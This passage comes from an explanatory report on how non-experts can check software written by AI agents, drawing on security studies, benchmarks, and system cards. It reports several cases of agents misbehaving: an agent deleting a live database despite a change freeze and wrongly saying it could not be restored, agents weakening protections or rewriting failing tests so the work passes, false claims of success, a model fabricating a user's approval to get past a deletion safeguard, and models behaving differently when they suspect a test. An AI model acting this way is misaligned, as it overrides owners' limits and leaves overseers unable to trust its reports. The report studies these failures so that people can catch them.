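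Another approach is to have people judge examples of what a program should do instead of its code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a tool that shows the user an example input and its result, asks whether the result is right, and discards every candidate program that conflicts with the answer. In a user study, people judged AI-written code more accurately with this help. A receptionist who can't read code can still say whether a booking for Sunday should be refused. But if she gets one example wrong, the tool discards all the correct programs and keeps only faulty ones.

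Interpretation is the hardest of the three to fix with better explanations. In a second survey, Virk and Liu broke the AI's account into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed that it had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. They also tried adding two alternatives to each step, such as other ways to measure error. People found the most flaws with the alternatives on four of the eight tasks, but did better without them on three others. Only four of the nine people shown the alternatives noticed the problem with the price, and some people found the alternatives too technical.

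Several participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods, which seems more promising. The square root of the mean squared error, 134 million, is about 11,600, so a typical prediction was off by roughly that amount, in the same units as sales. A marketing manager could compare that with an ordinary week's sales and decide whether the predictions were usable, without learning what a mean squared error is.

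Even a very clear explanation, however, may not help people notice what the AI left out. Virk and Liu's participants noticed things the AI had done wrong more often than things it had omitted. An explanation of the booking app's appointment page could accurately describe how the page finds the appointment, formats the date and displays the patient's reason for the visit. Unless the receptionist already knew that the page should also check who is asking, she would not learn from the explanation that this step was missing.

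## What faults reach users when nobody has checked?

The receptionist's booking app is an invented example, but researchers have looked for flaws in real applications. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly accessible applications written by AI and found that 182 had flaws an attacker could exploit.

### Two hundred live applications

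AI coding tools leave traces in the projects they work on. For example, Claude Code leaves a settings folder, and Lovable puts its name in the hidden description of a web page. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for these traces and found 74,800 repositories. They dropped projects that were tiny, enormous, barely documented or only tutorials. Of the rest, they kept only those whose first commit carried an AI tool's signature and in which AI accounted for at least 90 percent of both commits and lines of code. This left 9,041 projects, nearly all web applications. The researchers then randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that were live.

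This method shows that AI wrote the code, but not who directed it, and some owners may be programmers who read every line. But the median project in the collection had about 8,000 lines and went from first to last commit in eight days, which leaves little time for careful review.

Two coding agents, each with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and set aside flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent then traced whether an outsider could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Two of the researchers examined what was left and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186, so over 40 percent of the possible flaws were false alarms or too doubtful to count. Two outside experts audited 20 projects without seeing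 the results and found nothing that the method had missed.

The vulnerable applications had a median of six flaws each. The researchers rated 18 percent of all flaws critical and 47 percent high, on a scale from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Three kinds of flaw made up 60 percent of the total.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Share of all flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
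| Broken access control | People can see or change things they shouldn't | 29% | 64% |
| Injection | The application treats text from a visitor as code or commands | 17% | 54% |
| Authentication failure | The application doesn't properly establish who somebody is | 15% | 52% |

Some of these flaws would be easy to find by trying the application. In one login system, the agent left a note to add the password check later but never added it, so the live application let in anyone who entered a registered email address. An owner who always typed the correct password wouldn't notice, but entering a wrong one would have revealed the flaw. Other flaws never appear on the screen. One application saved backups of its database as files, which contained users' email addresses and scrambled passwords, and its owner uploaded them to a public repository along with the code.

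The study has no figures on how many people used these applications, and a flaw in a site with no visitors and no data harms nobody. It also covers only projects with public code, where some mistakes, such as uploading backups, are more serious. But at least one application, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information. It had a second flaw that would have let an attacker take full control of its server.

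### A working login in front of an open database

Broken access control, the most common kind of flaw, is often particularly hard for a builder to notice. Suppose the receptionist's app keeps its appointments in a database run by a hosting company. When a patient opens the app, the browser downloads a page that requests data directly from the database. The page includes a key that identifies the project to the hosting company. Every visitor's browser has to receive this key, so it can't be secret.

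A patient types a password, the hosting company confirms it, and the page requests that patient's appointments and displays them. The page may also block access to other patients' appointments. But that restriction is only in the page, and a person who knows how web applications work can send a request directly to the database.

The database therefore needs its own rules, known as row-level security, for who may read or change each record. Without them, a stranger who sends the public key gets back every appointment rather than nothing, even if the clinic's app requires users to log in.

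The receptionist sees nothing wrong because she always goes through the login page. A wrong password gets an error there, and a correct one brings up the right patient. Even the test with two made-up patients could pass if she tried it only through that page.

The missing rules also cause no errors, but a rule that is slightly too strict does. An agent asked to fix that error may remove the rule, as it did with the two-minute reservation. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws in their study to repairs like this, in which the agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a protection. In one case, the login service kept returning an error, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code.

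### Moltbook

This fault caused a much-reported exposure at Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and talk to each other. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the database key in the page within minutes. This kind of key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, but Moltbook's database had none.

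Anyone with the key could read about 4.75 million records. They included 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens that each let the holder post as one of the agents. Some of the private messages contained keys to accounts with other companies, such as OpenAI. The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 universal time on 31 January 2026, and 83 minutes later Moltbook had closed the tables that Wiz had named. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit any post, and after Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more open tables. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00 on 1 February. The repairs took less than three hours in total, so they were not difficult, but the founder needed someone to tell him about the problem and then to tell him twice more that it wasn't completely fixed.

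Wiz sells security products and stands to gain from such stories, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently. Deng and colleagues also cite an official record from 2025 of the same weakness, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in sites built with Lovable.

### Applications with no lock at all

In May 2026, several news outlets reported on a survey of vibe-coded applications by Red Access, an Israeli security company, but they disagreed about its findings. Futurism, summarising a Wired story, reported that 5,000 applications had almost no security or authentication and that 40 percent of them exposed sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that 5,000 applications contained sensitive corporate data.

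In an article for The Hacker News (2026), Red Access reported finding more than 380,000 publicly accessible items on the main vibe-coding platforms. About 5,000 appeared to belong to companies, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data without basic access controls. TechTarget reads the report the same way, so the Axios figure seems to be a mix-up.

The 40 percent is therefore a share of the corporate-looking applications that were already open to the public. It isn't the share of all companies' vibe-coded applications that leak, because the survey could not count private ones. The overall leak rate isn't about half a percent (2,000 divided by 380,000) either, because the 2,000 excludes applications that didn't look corporate.

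Red Access sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, and some of the platforms disputed its findings. Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses of the applications, and told Axios that owners had deliberately made two of them public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that public applications are expected to be accessible. But Axios checked several examples itself and found internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier, and a health company's list of active clinical trials.

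According to Red Access, some platforms published applications openly unless the user changed a setting. A marketing manager who builds a tool for five colleagues may think it is private because only those five have the link, without knowing that search engines can find it. Unlike the missing database rules, this mistake is easy for a non-expert to check for by opening the link in a browser where nobody is logged in, and one sentence of advice would be enough to prevent many of these leaks.

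### When somebody asked

At Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, a marketing employee who was not a developer used AI tools to build a prototype that assembled videos in the company's style. Another team then had to make it work for 10,000 employees. The AI recommended storing the files in a location that anyone on the internet could read. When the team questioned this, the AI claimed that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused.

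The AI's answer was partly true, because companies do keep the pictures on their websites in public storage. But this storage was going to hold unreleased marketing material and data about audiences. A person without technical training might well have asked whether public storage was safe, but would probably have accepted the AI's answer.

The team caught a second mistake before running the code. The AI had given one of the program's accounts permission to create access passes for databases and other systems that the video tool didn't need. The tool would have worked with this permission, but an attacker who took over the account could have moved through the company's whole cloud workspace.

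### A deletion without an attacker

Some losses involve no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated this instruction eleven times in capital letters.

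The agent also told him that restoring the old data would not work. He tried anyway and got it back. Someone less confident might have believed the agent and started over.

The cause was the platform's setup. Most professional teams keep a development database with test data, where mistakes don't matter, and a separate production database that customers use. Replit at the time used one database for both. SaaStr admits in its account that this possibility had never occurred to them. The preview and the live application looked separate, and a builder would have had to ask about the database to learn that they shared one.

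Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit began to separate the two databases within days, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved the restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent's sessions use the development database and the agent reads live data through a copy it can't change. This protects people who have never heard of a production database, and it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The owner can still lose data by publishing a program that deletes the wrong records.

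### Programs that work and programs that are safe

People discovered these cases because something went wrong or because they went looking, so the cases can't show how often AI writes unsafe code. Benchmarks can measure this if they check whether each program does what the request says and also test the same program by attacking it.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities, most from a public catalogue of known flaws. They removed the code around each flaw and asked an agent to write it again, in three versions of the task that ranged from one function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security, much as a non-expert's request would. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and tried the original attack on it.

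The six agents produced working code for 74 to 91 percent of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 25 percent. An owner who tried these programs would have been satisfied with most of them, though most of those were open to attack. An agent that avoided a flaw once also did not reliably avoid it again. The best agent got all three versions right for only 12 percent of the vulnerabilities.

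The 25 percent figure overstates the danger of an ordinary request, because every task contains a known trap and Wu and colleagues favoured the difficult ones. BaxBench, an older benchmark, instead consists of requests for 28 kinds of web application backend (the part that runs on a server) in 14 programming environments. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives published results for three versions of these requests.

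| Request | Works | Works and resists the attacks | Working programs with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| General reminder to follow good security practice | 85% | 66% | 22% |
| Names the weaknesses to avoid | 81% | 69% | 15% |

About a third of the working programs were unsafe when nobody mentioned security. Adding a general reminder about security, which anyone could do, reduced the number of unsafe programs by more than a third. Naming the right weaknesses helped further, but fewer programs worked, and a non-expert wouldn't know which weaknesses to name.

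### Professionals ship flawed software too

Human programmers make the same mistakes. Each task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues comes from a real project whose original code failed the security test, so the original developers would score zero. That score would be unfair, because Wu and colleagues chose only places where the developers had failed. But it means that the AI's score of 25 percent can't show that AI is worse than people.

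The 91 percent in the study by Deng and colleagues has a similar problem, because they didn't audit any human-written applications in the same way. Four AI audits followed by a search for ways to break in would probably find faults in many small businesses' websites, whoever wrote them. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figures for software in general, but warn against comparing them directly with their own. Broken access control affects 3.7 percent of applications in OWASP's figures and 64 percent in theirs. Because OWASP's figures cover different software and come from different methods, this doesn't show that vibe-coded applications are about 17 times worse.

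Few studies directly compare AI-written code with human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) observes that security benchmarks typically have no matching human-written code, and that direct comparisons are narrow. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that humans had introduced more than 75 percent of the vulnerabilities in its sample, but comparing flaw rates also requires knowing how much of the code humans wrote. If they wrote 90 percent of it and introduced 75 percent of the flaws, AI's code had three times as many flaws per line as theirs, and if they wrote 60 percent, AI's code had half as many.

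The best comparison of AI and human code so far is *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They collected code with a comment crediting an AI tool, and matched each piece with code of similar length from the same project, written before AI first appeared there. An automatic scanner gave 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. The rate of high-risk warnings was about 0.5 per thousand lines for both.

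Nearly half of the warnings in both groups concerned unused or ineffective code, which is untidy but seldom dangerous. Such scanners also often fail to detect a missing access rule. More importantly, developers had chosen to keep this code and had often edited it. Mao and colleagues describe their results as the combined effect of the model and the people who integrated its code. The study is therefore less reassuring about people who publish whatever the AI gives them than about programmers who use AI.

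To set a fair baseline, researchers would give professional developers and AI agents the same descriptions of applications to build. A security reviewer would then spend a fixed time on half of each group's applications, and testers who didn't know which group had built each one would attack them all. Comparing the unreviewed applications would show how much better or worse the AI's code is than the professionals', and comparing reviewed with unreviewed ones would show what review adds. The researchers would also have to report costs, since a professional with two weeks and a security budget should do better than a $22 run of an agent.

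Even this would leave out what people would have used otherwise. The Romanian teacher's alternative was a database file that her co-author could make in Microsoft Access. A file like that on a school computer may have no access rules, but strangers on the internet can't reach it. Some of the risk therefore comes from how easy AI makes it to put things online, and that risk would remain even if AI wrote code as well as a professional.

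### The model's part and the missing review's part

Deng and colleagues also searched the code, comments and change history for the origin of each flaw. In 55 percent of cases, the agent had left out a protection that the request hadn't mentioned, such as checking on the server whether a user has permission. In another 15 percent, it had designed something fit for a demonstration, for example by storing access keys with only a trivial disguise. In 9 percent, it had added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it.

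Only about 7 percent of the faults came from the owner, who had either asked for something unsafe or failed to do a task that the agent had left to them without saying so. This figure is probably too low, because most owners' requests are missing from the repository. It also rests on the assumption that an agent should supply protections nobody asked for, which seems reasonable, since people expect the same of a builder or an electrician.

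A flaw reaches users only if the model creates it and nobody catches it. Suppose that a third of working applications have a serious flaw, as in BaxBench. If a reviewer catches half of the flaws, a sixth of the applications reach users with one. A model that made half as many mistakes would give the same result without a reviewer. Dividing the blame into percentages between the model and the lack of review therefore makes little sense. A non-expert catches almost none of the flaws that never show on the screen, so users' safety from those flaws depends almost entirely on how often the model gets things right.

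Deng and colleagues found that that frequency varies a great deal. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back. They ran each version of the experiment three times, mostly with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model.

| Version | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, as from a non-expert | 26% |
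| Same, plus "ready for production" | 11% |
| Same, with security instructions built into the agent | 12% |
| Same, plus a request for well-structured code | 23% |
| Same, plus a request to review the changes | 24% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 46% |
| Short request, weaker model | 40% |
| Short request, stronger model | 26% |

The model could evidently avoid many of these flaws, because telling it that the code should be ready for production more than halved the rate. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents whose programs worked but were insecure had been less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for hidden security risks, and that training on such planning and testing improved the results. So part of the problem is what agents do by default, which their makers can change. But the strongest model did no better than the middle one, so a more capable model won't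 necessarily fix the problem.

The detailed request led to much worse security. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the technical instructions literally and had less room for its own judgment about security. A non-expert who copies a detailed technical prompt from the internet could therefore get a less safe program than one who asks in plain words.

Chance also played a part. In 22 percent of cases, three runs with the same project, request and model did not all have the same outcome, so two receptionists could type the same sentence and only one of them would get an app that protects her patients.

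In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had explicitly noted the risk while working but still delivered the unsafe code. It often added a warning, a recommendation or a code comment instead of fixing the problem.

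## Can the AI check its own work and report on it truthfully?

The receptionist will never open the code, so she won't see a risk that the agent notes only in a code comment. She reads the agent's last message, which may tell her only that the app is finished and all tests pass. That message can be wrong because the agent missed a fault or because it found one and left it out. Better checking helps the agent find more faults, but she will learn about them only if the agent reports them honestly.

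### What an agent learns by running its code

An agent runs its program and fixes whatever crashes, so it finds many faults it would miss by rereading the code. It can also write tests and rerun them after every change, which helps catch new features that break old ones.

Having an AI check its own work can work very well for small programs with clear instructions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 written specifications for three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. The model wrote each program and tests for it, then had up to five rounds to fix whatever failed. It built each service five times, and all 15 programs passed tests it had never seen.

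On harder tasks, an agent can depend heavily on having something to check its work against. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers and keeps their layout. The translators scored 0 out of 100 on unseen papers when the coding agents had no example documents to try, and averaged 34 when they had two. There were only three attempts per condition, but a non-expert who can supply a couple of worked examples should probably do so. Telling the agent to invent more cases and test itself on them brought a smaller improvement, which was within the normal variation between attempts.

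Asking an agent to look over its work also did little for security in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

### One misreading, repeated in the tests

Suppose the clinic starts taking a £20 deposit, and the receptionist tells the agent that patients get it back if they cancel two days before the appointment. Everyone at the clinic knows this means two working days, because the office is closed at weekends and the staff need time to fill the slot, but the agent writes the rule as 48 hours. A patient due at 10:00 on Monday cancels at 16:00 on Friday, 66 hours ahead, and the app wrongly refunds the deposit.

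The agent also writes tests for the rule. One checks that cancelling 72 hours ahead gives a refund, another that cancelling 24 hours ahead gives none, and a third checks the result at exactly 48 hours. All of them pass, and more tests like them would pass too, because the expected results come from the same 48-hour rule as the code. The tests can show that the code follows the agent's reading of the rule, but not that the clinic meant the same thing.

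Wang, Yang and colleagues make the same point about tests in general in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. If an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether they capture the request. Unlike a professional, the receptionist can't do this by reading the tests, but she would spot the mistake immediately if somebody showed her the example of the patient who cancels on Friday.

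Sion and April separate this problem into two gaps. A program can fail to match its specification, and a good check can find that. The specification can also fail to match what people want, and comparing the program with the specification will not reveal it. The receptionist's sentence about two days has this second fault, so a person at the clinic has to catch it.

The experiment did not reveal a shared misreading, probably because the specifications were precise and the model was strong. It did reveal a different weakness in the model's tests.

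### Giving the checking to a separate agent

To measure how good the tests were, Sion and April made 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault, and counted how many the tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85 percent.

The builder's tests would miss one fault in how the service handles repeated payments. If a connection drops during a payment, the person may try again, and the service has to recognise the second attempt as the same payment. It does this with a key, which should belong to the user. If the key belongs to the login session instead, someone who logs in again before retrying could pay twice. The builder got this right in every run but never tested it, so a later change could break it without any test failing. This is a danger for an owner who keeps asking for new features.

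Sion and April then gave the checking to an agent that had not seen the builder's conversation or tests. In the fullest version, this agent first wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests before letting the agent read the code and add more.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh start, from the specification only | 90.6% |
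| Same model, fresh start, from the specification and code | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification first and code afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code afterwards | 85.1% |

The improvement from 85 to 95 percent comes from few cases. The separate checker did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the rest. It had no advantage on the loans service.

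Besides a second agent, they propose that the builder receive only the inputs that went wrong and never the checker's tests, so that it couldn't write its program to fit the tests. The checker would not repair anything, because it would then be judging its own work. Before building starts, a person would approve a list of what the checks must demonstrate. For a document service, the list might include that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a search or an export.

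Such a list grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so a person could still read it when the program is far too long to read. The receptionist could find the 48-hour refund on it and correct it before the agent wrote any code. But the experiment did not test this. The checkers worked directly from the specification, and nobody drew up or approved a list.

A fresh reader may also notice unclear instructions. Checkers that started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, and the Claude checkers raised two of them in most runs. No checker asked whether an administrator may read everybody's documents. The receptionist might therefore be asked what "two days" means, but she can't count on it.

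### When a second model's errors are independent

A second check helps much more if it misses different faults from the first. The chance that both miss a fault is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. If each check misses 15 percent of faults, about 2 percent get past both when their errors are independent, but 15 percent do when both miss the same faults.

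Full independence is hard to achieve even among people. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote separately tended to fail together. Two copies of one model also share their training.

Their own counts allow a rough test of this. With 46 faults and five runs, the fullest checker had 230 chances to catch a fault. Its first phase missed 17. Its second phase missed 10 of those 17 (59 percent), but only 13 percent of the faults that the first had caught. One might have expected less overlap, since the second phase could see the first phase's tests and could have concentrated on what they left out. Five of those 10 misses came from a single fault in the loans service, which neither the builder nor any Claude checker caught in any run.

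GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught fewer faults than the Claude checker and did not do better on any single fault. This was only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been weaker at the task. There is also some evidence that using a different company's model can help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays a claim by Anthropic that one security firm tried several leading models, and that the others had all missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Models evidently don't all find the same bugs. But the claim leaves out how many bugs the others found that Mythos missed, so it may show only that Mythos is better.

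What the second agent looks at probably matters more. If it reads the builder's code and finds a neat 48-hour rule, it is likely to accept the builder's interpretation. If it doesn't run the code, it may not notice that the program doesn't work. In AgentSWE, an AI judge graded the source code of newly built agents without running it. With the weakest builder excluded, the judge's scores averaged 44 out of 100 for agents that later failed completely and 46 for those that achieved something. A non-expert should therefore ask the second agent to try to break the running program, not just review its code.

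The most independent evidence would come from outside the models. If the clinic has a record of last year's cancellations and refunds, somebody can run those cases through the app and compare the refunds. A few late-Friday cancellations would expose the misunderstanding, even if all the models shared it.

### Reviewing agents in a healthcare practice

The operator of the healthcare platform in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had several layers of AI review. A separate agent with no access to the development conversation reviewed each change, and other agents occasionally audited larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, and none of them saw the others' answers. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had agents deliberately recreate a failure and check whether the test caught it.

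The researchers compared the project's checks with four public security sources that nobody had consulted when creating them, and found that the checks addressed 69 of 84 items. That is impressively broad coverage for someone without formal training in software. However, a check can exist without working, and the study doesn't report how many bugs the reviewing agents caught or missed. The reviewers also came from the same family of models as the builder, so they may have tended to miss the same problems.

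Most of the failures the study describes were in the checking software itself. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. For example, if 20 of 100 checks crashed and 78 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 97.5 percent.

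The most damaging mistake was a false alarm. A monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had only sent the operator a message, she would have lost a few minutes. Non-experts should therefore be especially careful about letting one agent act on another's findings without human approval.

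### When the agent reports success

In the cases so far, there was no sign that the agents had evidence of their errors. Wang, Qian and colleagues also compared agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve existing agents, or about 15 percent overall. All nine of these reports claimed success. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so in this study an admission of unfinished work was more reliable than a claim of success.

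Some of the finished products made false reports too. In another set of tasks, agents added features to existing AI products, and in 13 of 33 cases the resulting product reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation tool left four of its five required sections empty in every unseen case and still reported that the work was complete.

A report can also match the records and still leave the owner badly misinformed. In eleven attempts, a newly built agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples its builder could see, but these agents averaged 9.9 on new cases. A builder that reported passing its examples would have been telling the truth. The tasks were harder than most of what non-experts ask for, and stronger models have appeared since, so 15 percent is probably too high for a simple booking app. It is still worrying that agents falsely claimed success when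 the evidence against it was in their own files.

### What the developers' own tests show

AI companies publish system cards, which report how a new model did in tests. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic described a test close to the non-expert's situation. The researchers gave a model the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked it to summarise the work. Some requests began by praising the work. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using only transcripts of sessions in which a model had misled the user.

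Newer Claude models gave dishonest summaries far less often than earlier ones. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the card's figures as 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes, however, that the transcripts were shorter than real sessions with similar failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the models' training sessions. In 0.18 percent of them, the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59 percent for the older Opus 4.6. The automatic check flagged only obvious cases, so the true rates are higher.

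The figures of 0.18, 4.6 and 15 percent measure different things. The first is a share of all sessions, including those that went well and left no failure to hide. The other two come from tests in which failure was certain or very common. For an owner, the most useful figure would be how often a program has a serious fault when the agent reports success, but none of these tests measures that.

Greater honesty can only partly reduce that figure. Suppose an agent makes 100 programs and has evidence that 10 of them failed. If it hides 65 percent of those failures, the owner receives six or seven bad programs with a false report. If it hides 5 percent, the owner receives fewer than one on average. But if another 30 programs contain a fault that the agent never found, even a perfectly honest agent will present all 30 as finished.

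Progress is also uneven. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In one rare case during internal use, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model fabricated it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Reuters then reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests.

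It is also uncertain how well such tests predict ordinary use. Compared with other recent Claude models, the newest ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### What the companies ask of their models

Both companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Claude should not hand over a weaker result while pretending it is the full one. If it can't find a real solution that makes failing tests pass, it should tell the user rather than use a trick to pass the tests. In the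 June system card, Anthropic adds that Claude should point out failures in its work even when the user doesn't ask about them.

OpenAI's Model Spec asks models not to mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. Models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, taking into account how much harm a mistake could cause. By this standard, a model should tell the receptionist if it is unsure who can read medical records, but it need not mention a doubt about the colour of a button.

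These rules describe what the companies are aiming for, but in the tests models didn't always follow them. Users are more likely to get a truthful report if they ask directly. In another of Anthropic's tests, models came across leaked answers while solving a problem. Mythos 5 failed to report this in about a quarter of cases, even when instructed to. Yet when asked specifically afterwards, Claude models disclosed it in the vast majority of cases. Leaked answers aren't the same as failed tests, but it takes little effort to ask an agent which tests failed, which ones it skipped and what it never tried.

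### A report that a non-expert can use

"Done, all 42 tests pass" gives the receptionist nothing to act on. Sion and April propose a report that goes through the requirements one by one and lists for each what the checks confirmed, what they found broken and what nobody tested. They deliberately leave out an overall score, because there is no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. For the booking app, some entries might look like this:

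| Entry in the report | What the receptionist can do |
|---|---|
| Tested: a patient cancels on Friday at 16:00 for Monday at 10:00 and gets £20 back | See that this breaks the clinic's rule, and correct it |
| Not tested: two patients book the same slot at the same moment | Ask for a test before sending out the link |
| Not tested: restoring the data from a backup | Ask the agent to restore a copy, and look at the result |
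| Needs a specialist: whether one patient can open another's record | Keep the app private until somebody qualified has checked |

The first entry is useful because it describes an event at the clinic. An entry that read "Refund boundary test passed" would refer to the same test but hide the mistake.

An honest report can still mislead a reader through its wording. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to add a calculation to an existing program that treated people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and explained the change. Mythos 5 wrote that the zeros pulled the averages down, but kept them and called the practice a "convention". An analyst would know what to do with that remark, but a non-expert might well think nothing was wrong.

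An agent that warns about everything to be safe makes its warnings less useful. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious problem. If the agent gives the same warning about all 100, the owner can't tell which ones are bad. If it instead warns about nine of the ten bad programs and nine of the 90 good ones, half of its warnings are right, and the owner has reason to take each one seriously. Anthropic's constitution also counts needless caveats as a fault, and the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged one.

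A thorough checker can easily raise too many false alarms, even when few of its tests are wrong. If a program has to pass 100 tests and each test has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50 percent. Sion and April found that only 0.7 percent of the most thorough checker's tests were wrong, but it would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs if a single failed test had been enough to stop a release.

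Their first count was even worse, at 14 of 15, because the software that ran the tests had a defect and reported many valid tests as failures. In one run the builder correctly identified the problem and left its program unchanged. A programmer could have read the error message and agreed, but a non-expert would have seen one agent report a failure and another deny it, with no obvious way to tell which was right.

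Showing the disputed case in ordinary terms would help if the dispute is about refunds, but probably not if it is about how a piece of software calls a test. Sion and April, whose own experiment had no human users, call for a study of whether people make better release decisions with their kind of report than with a plain pass or fail.

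## What else can take the place of an expert reader?

When one agent reports a fault and another denies it, the owner needs evidence from another source. An expert could read the code, but most non-experts don't have one available. They may have old records, knowledge of their own subject, or a platform that rules out some mistakes, and an AI can sometimes supply a mathematical proof. Each of these still requires something from the owner, and none covers everything an expert would look for.

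### Last month's accounts

Suppose the clinic's bookkeeper has an agent write a program that turns bank records and invoices into monthly accounts. She has already done the March accounts by hand, so she can check the program without reading its code. She runs it on March's records and compares the two sets of accounts line by line. If the program puts £1,240 under medical supplies and she had £1,420, at least one figure is wrong, and the invoices will show which.

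The check works because the expected figures come from outside the program. *spectroxide* (2026) describes software, built with AI help, for studying the radiation left over from the early universe. The project had 375 tests whose expected results came from the program's own output, so they could not detect a systematic error in it. Claude also tended to change failing tests to fit the code, but did so less when the developers insisted on expected results from an independent source.

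Few people seem to check code by comparing its output with an earlier result. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 7.5 percent of the answers about checking mentioned doing this, while 53 percent mentioned running the code. Researchers often have no earlier result because they want to find out something new. Checking a sample takes less work. Of the 18 data visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), five picked out a few data points to check, and five compared summary figures, such as the smallest and largest values, with what they expected.

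A test on March's records covers only the kinds of entries made in March. If the awkward entries, such as year-end adjustments, fall in just two months of the year, testing one month picked at random will miss them 83 percent of the time, and testing three will still miss them 55 percent of the time. But the bookkeeper knows which months had awkward entries and can choose those. She should also keep some months back from the agent for testing, since agents can do very well on examples they have seen and badly on new ones.

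Her own accounts may also contain mistakes, as the spreadsheet studies suggest. A mismatch is useful whichever set is wrong, but if she misunderstood a tax rule and passed the mistake on to the agent, the two sets will agree and both will be wrong.

### A number that stood for nothing

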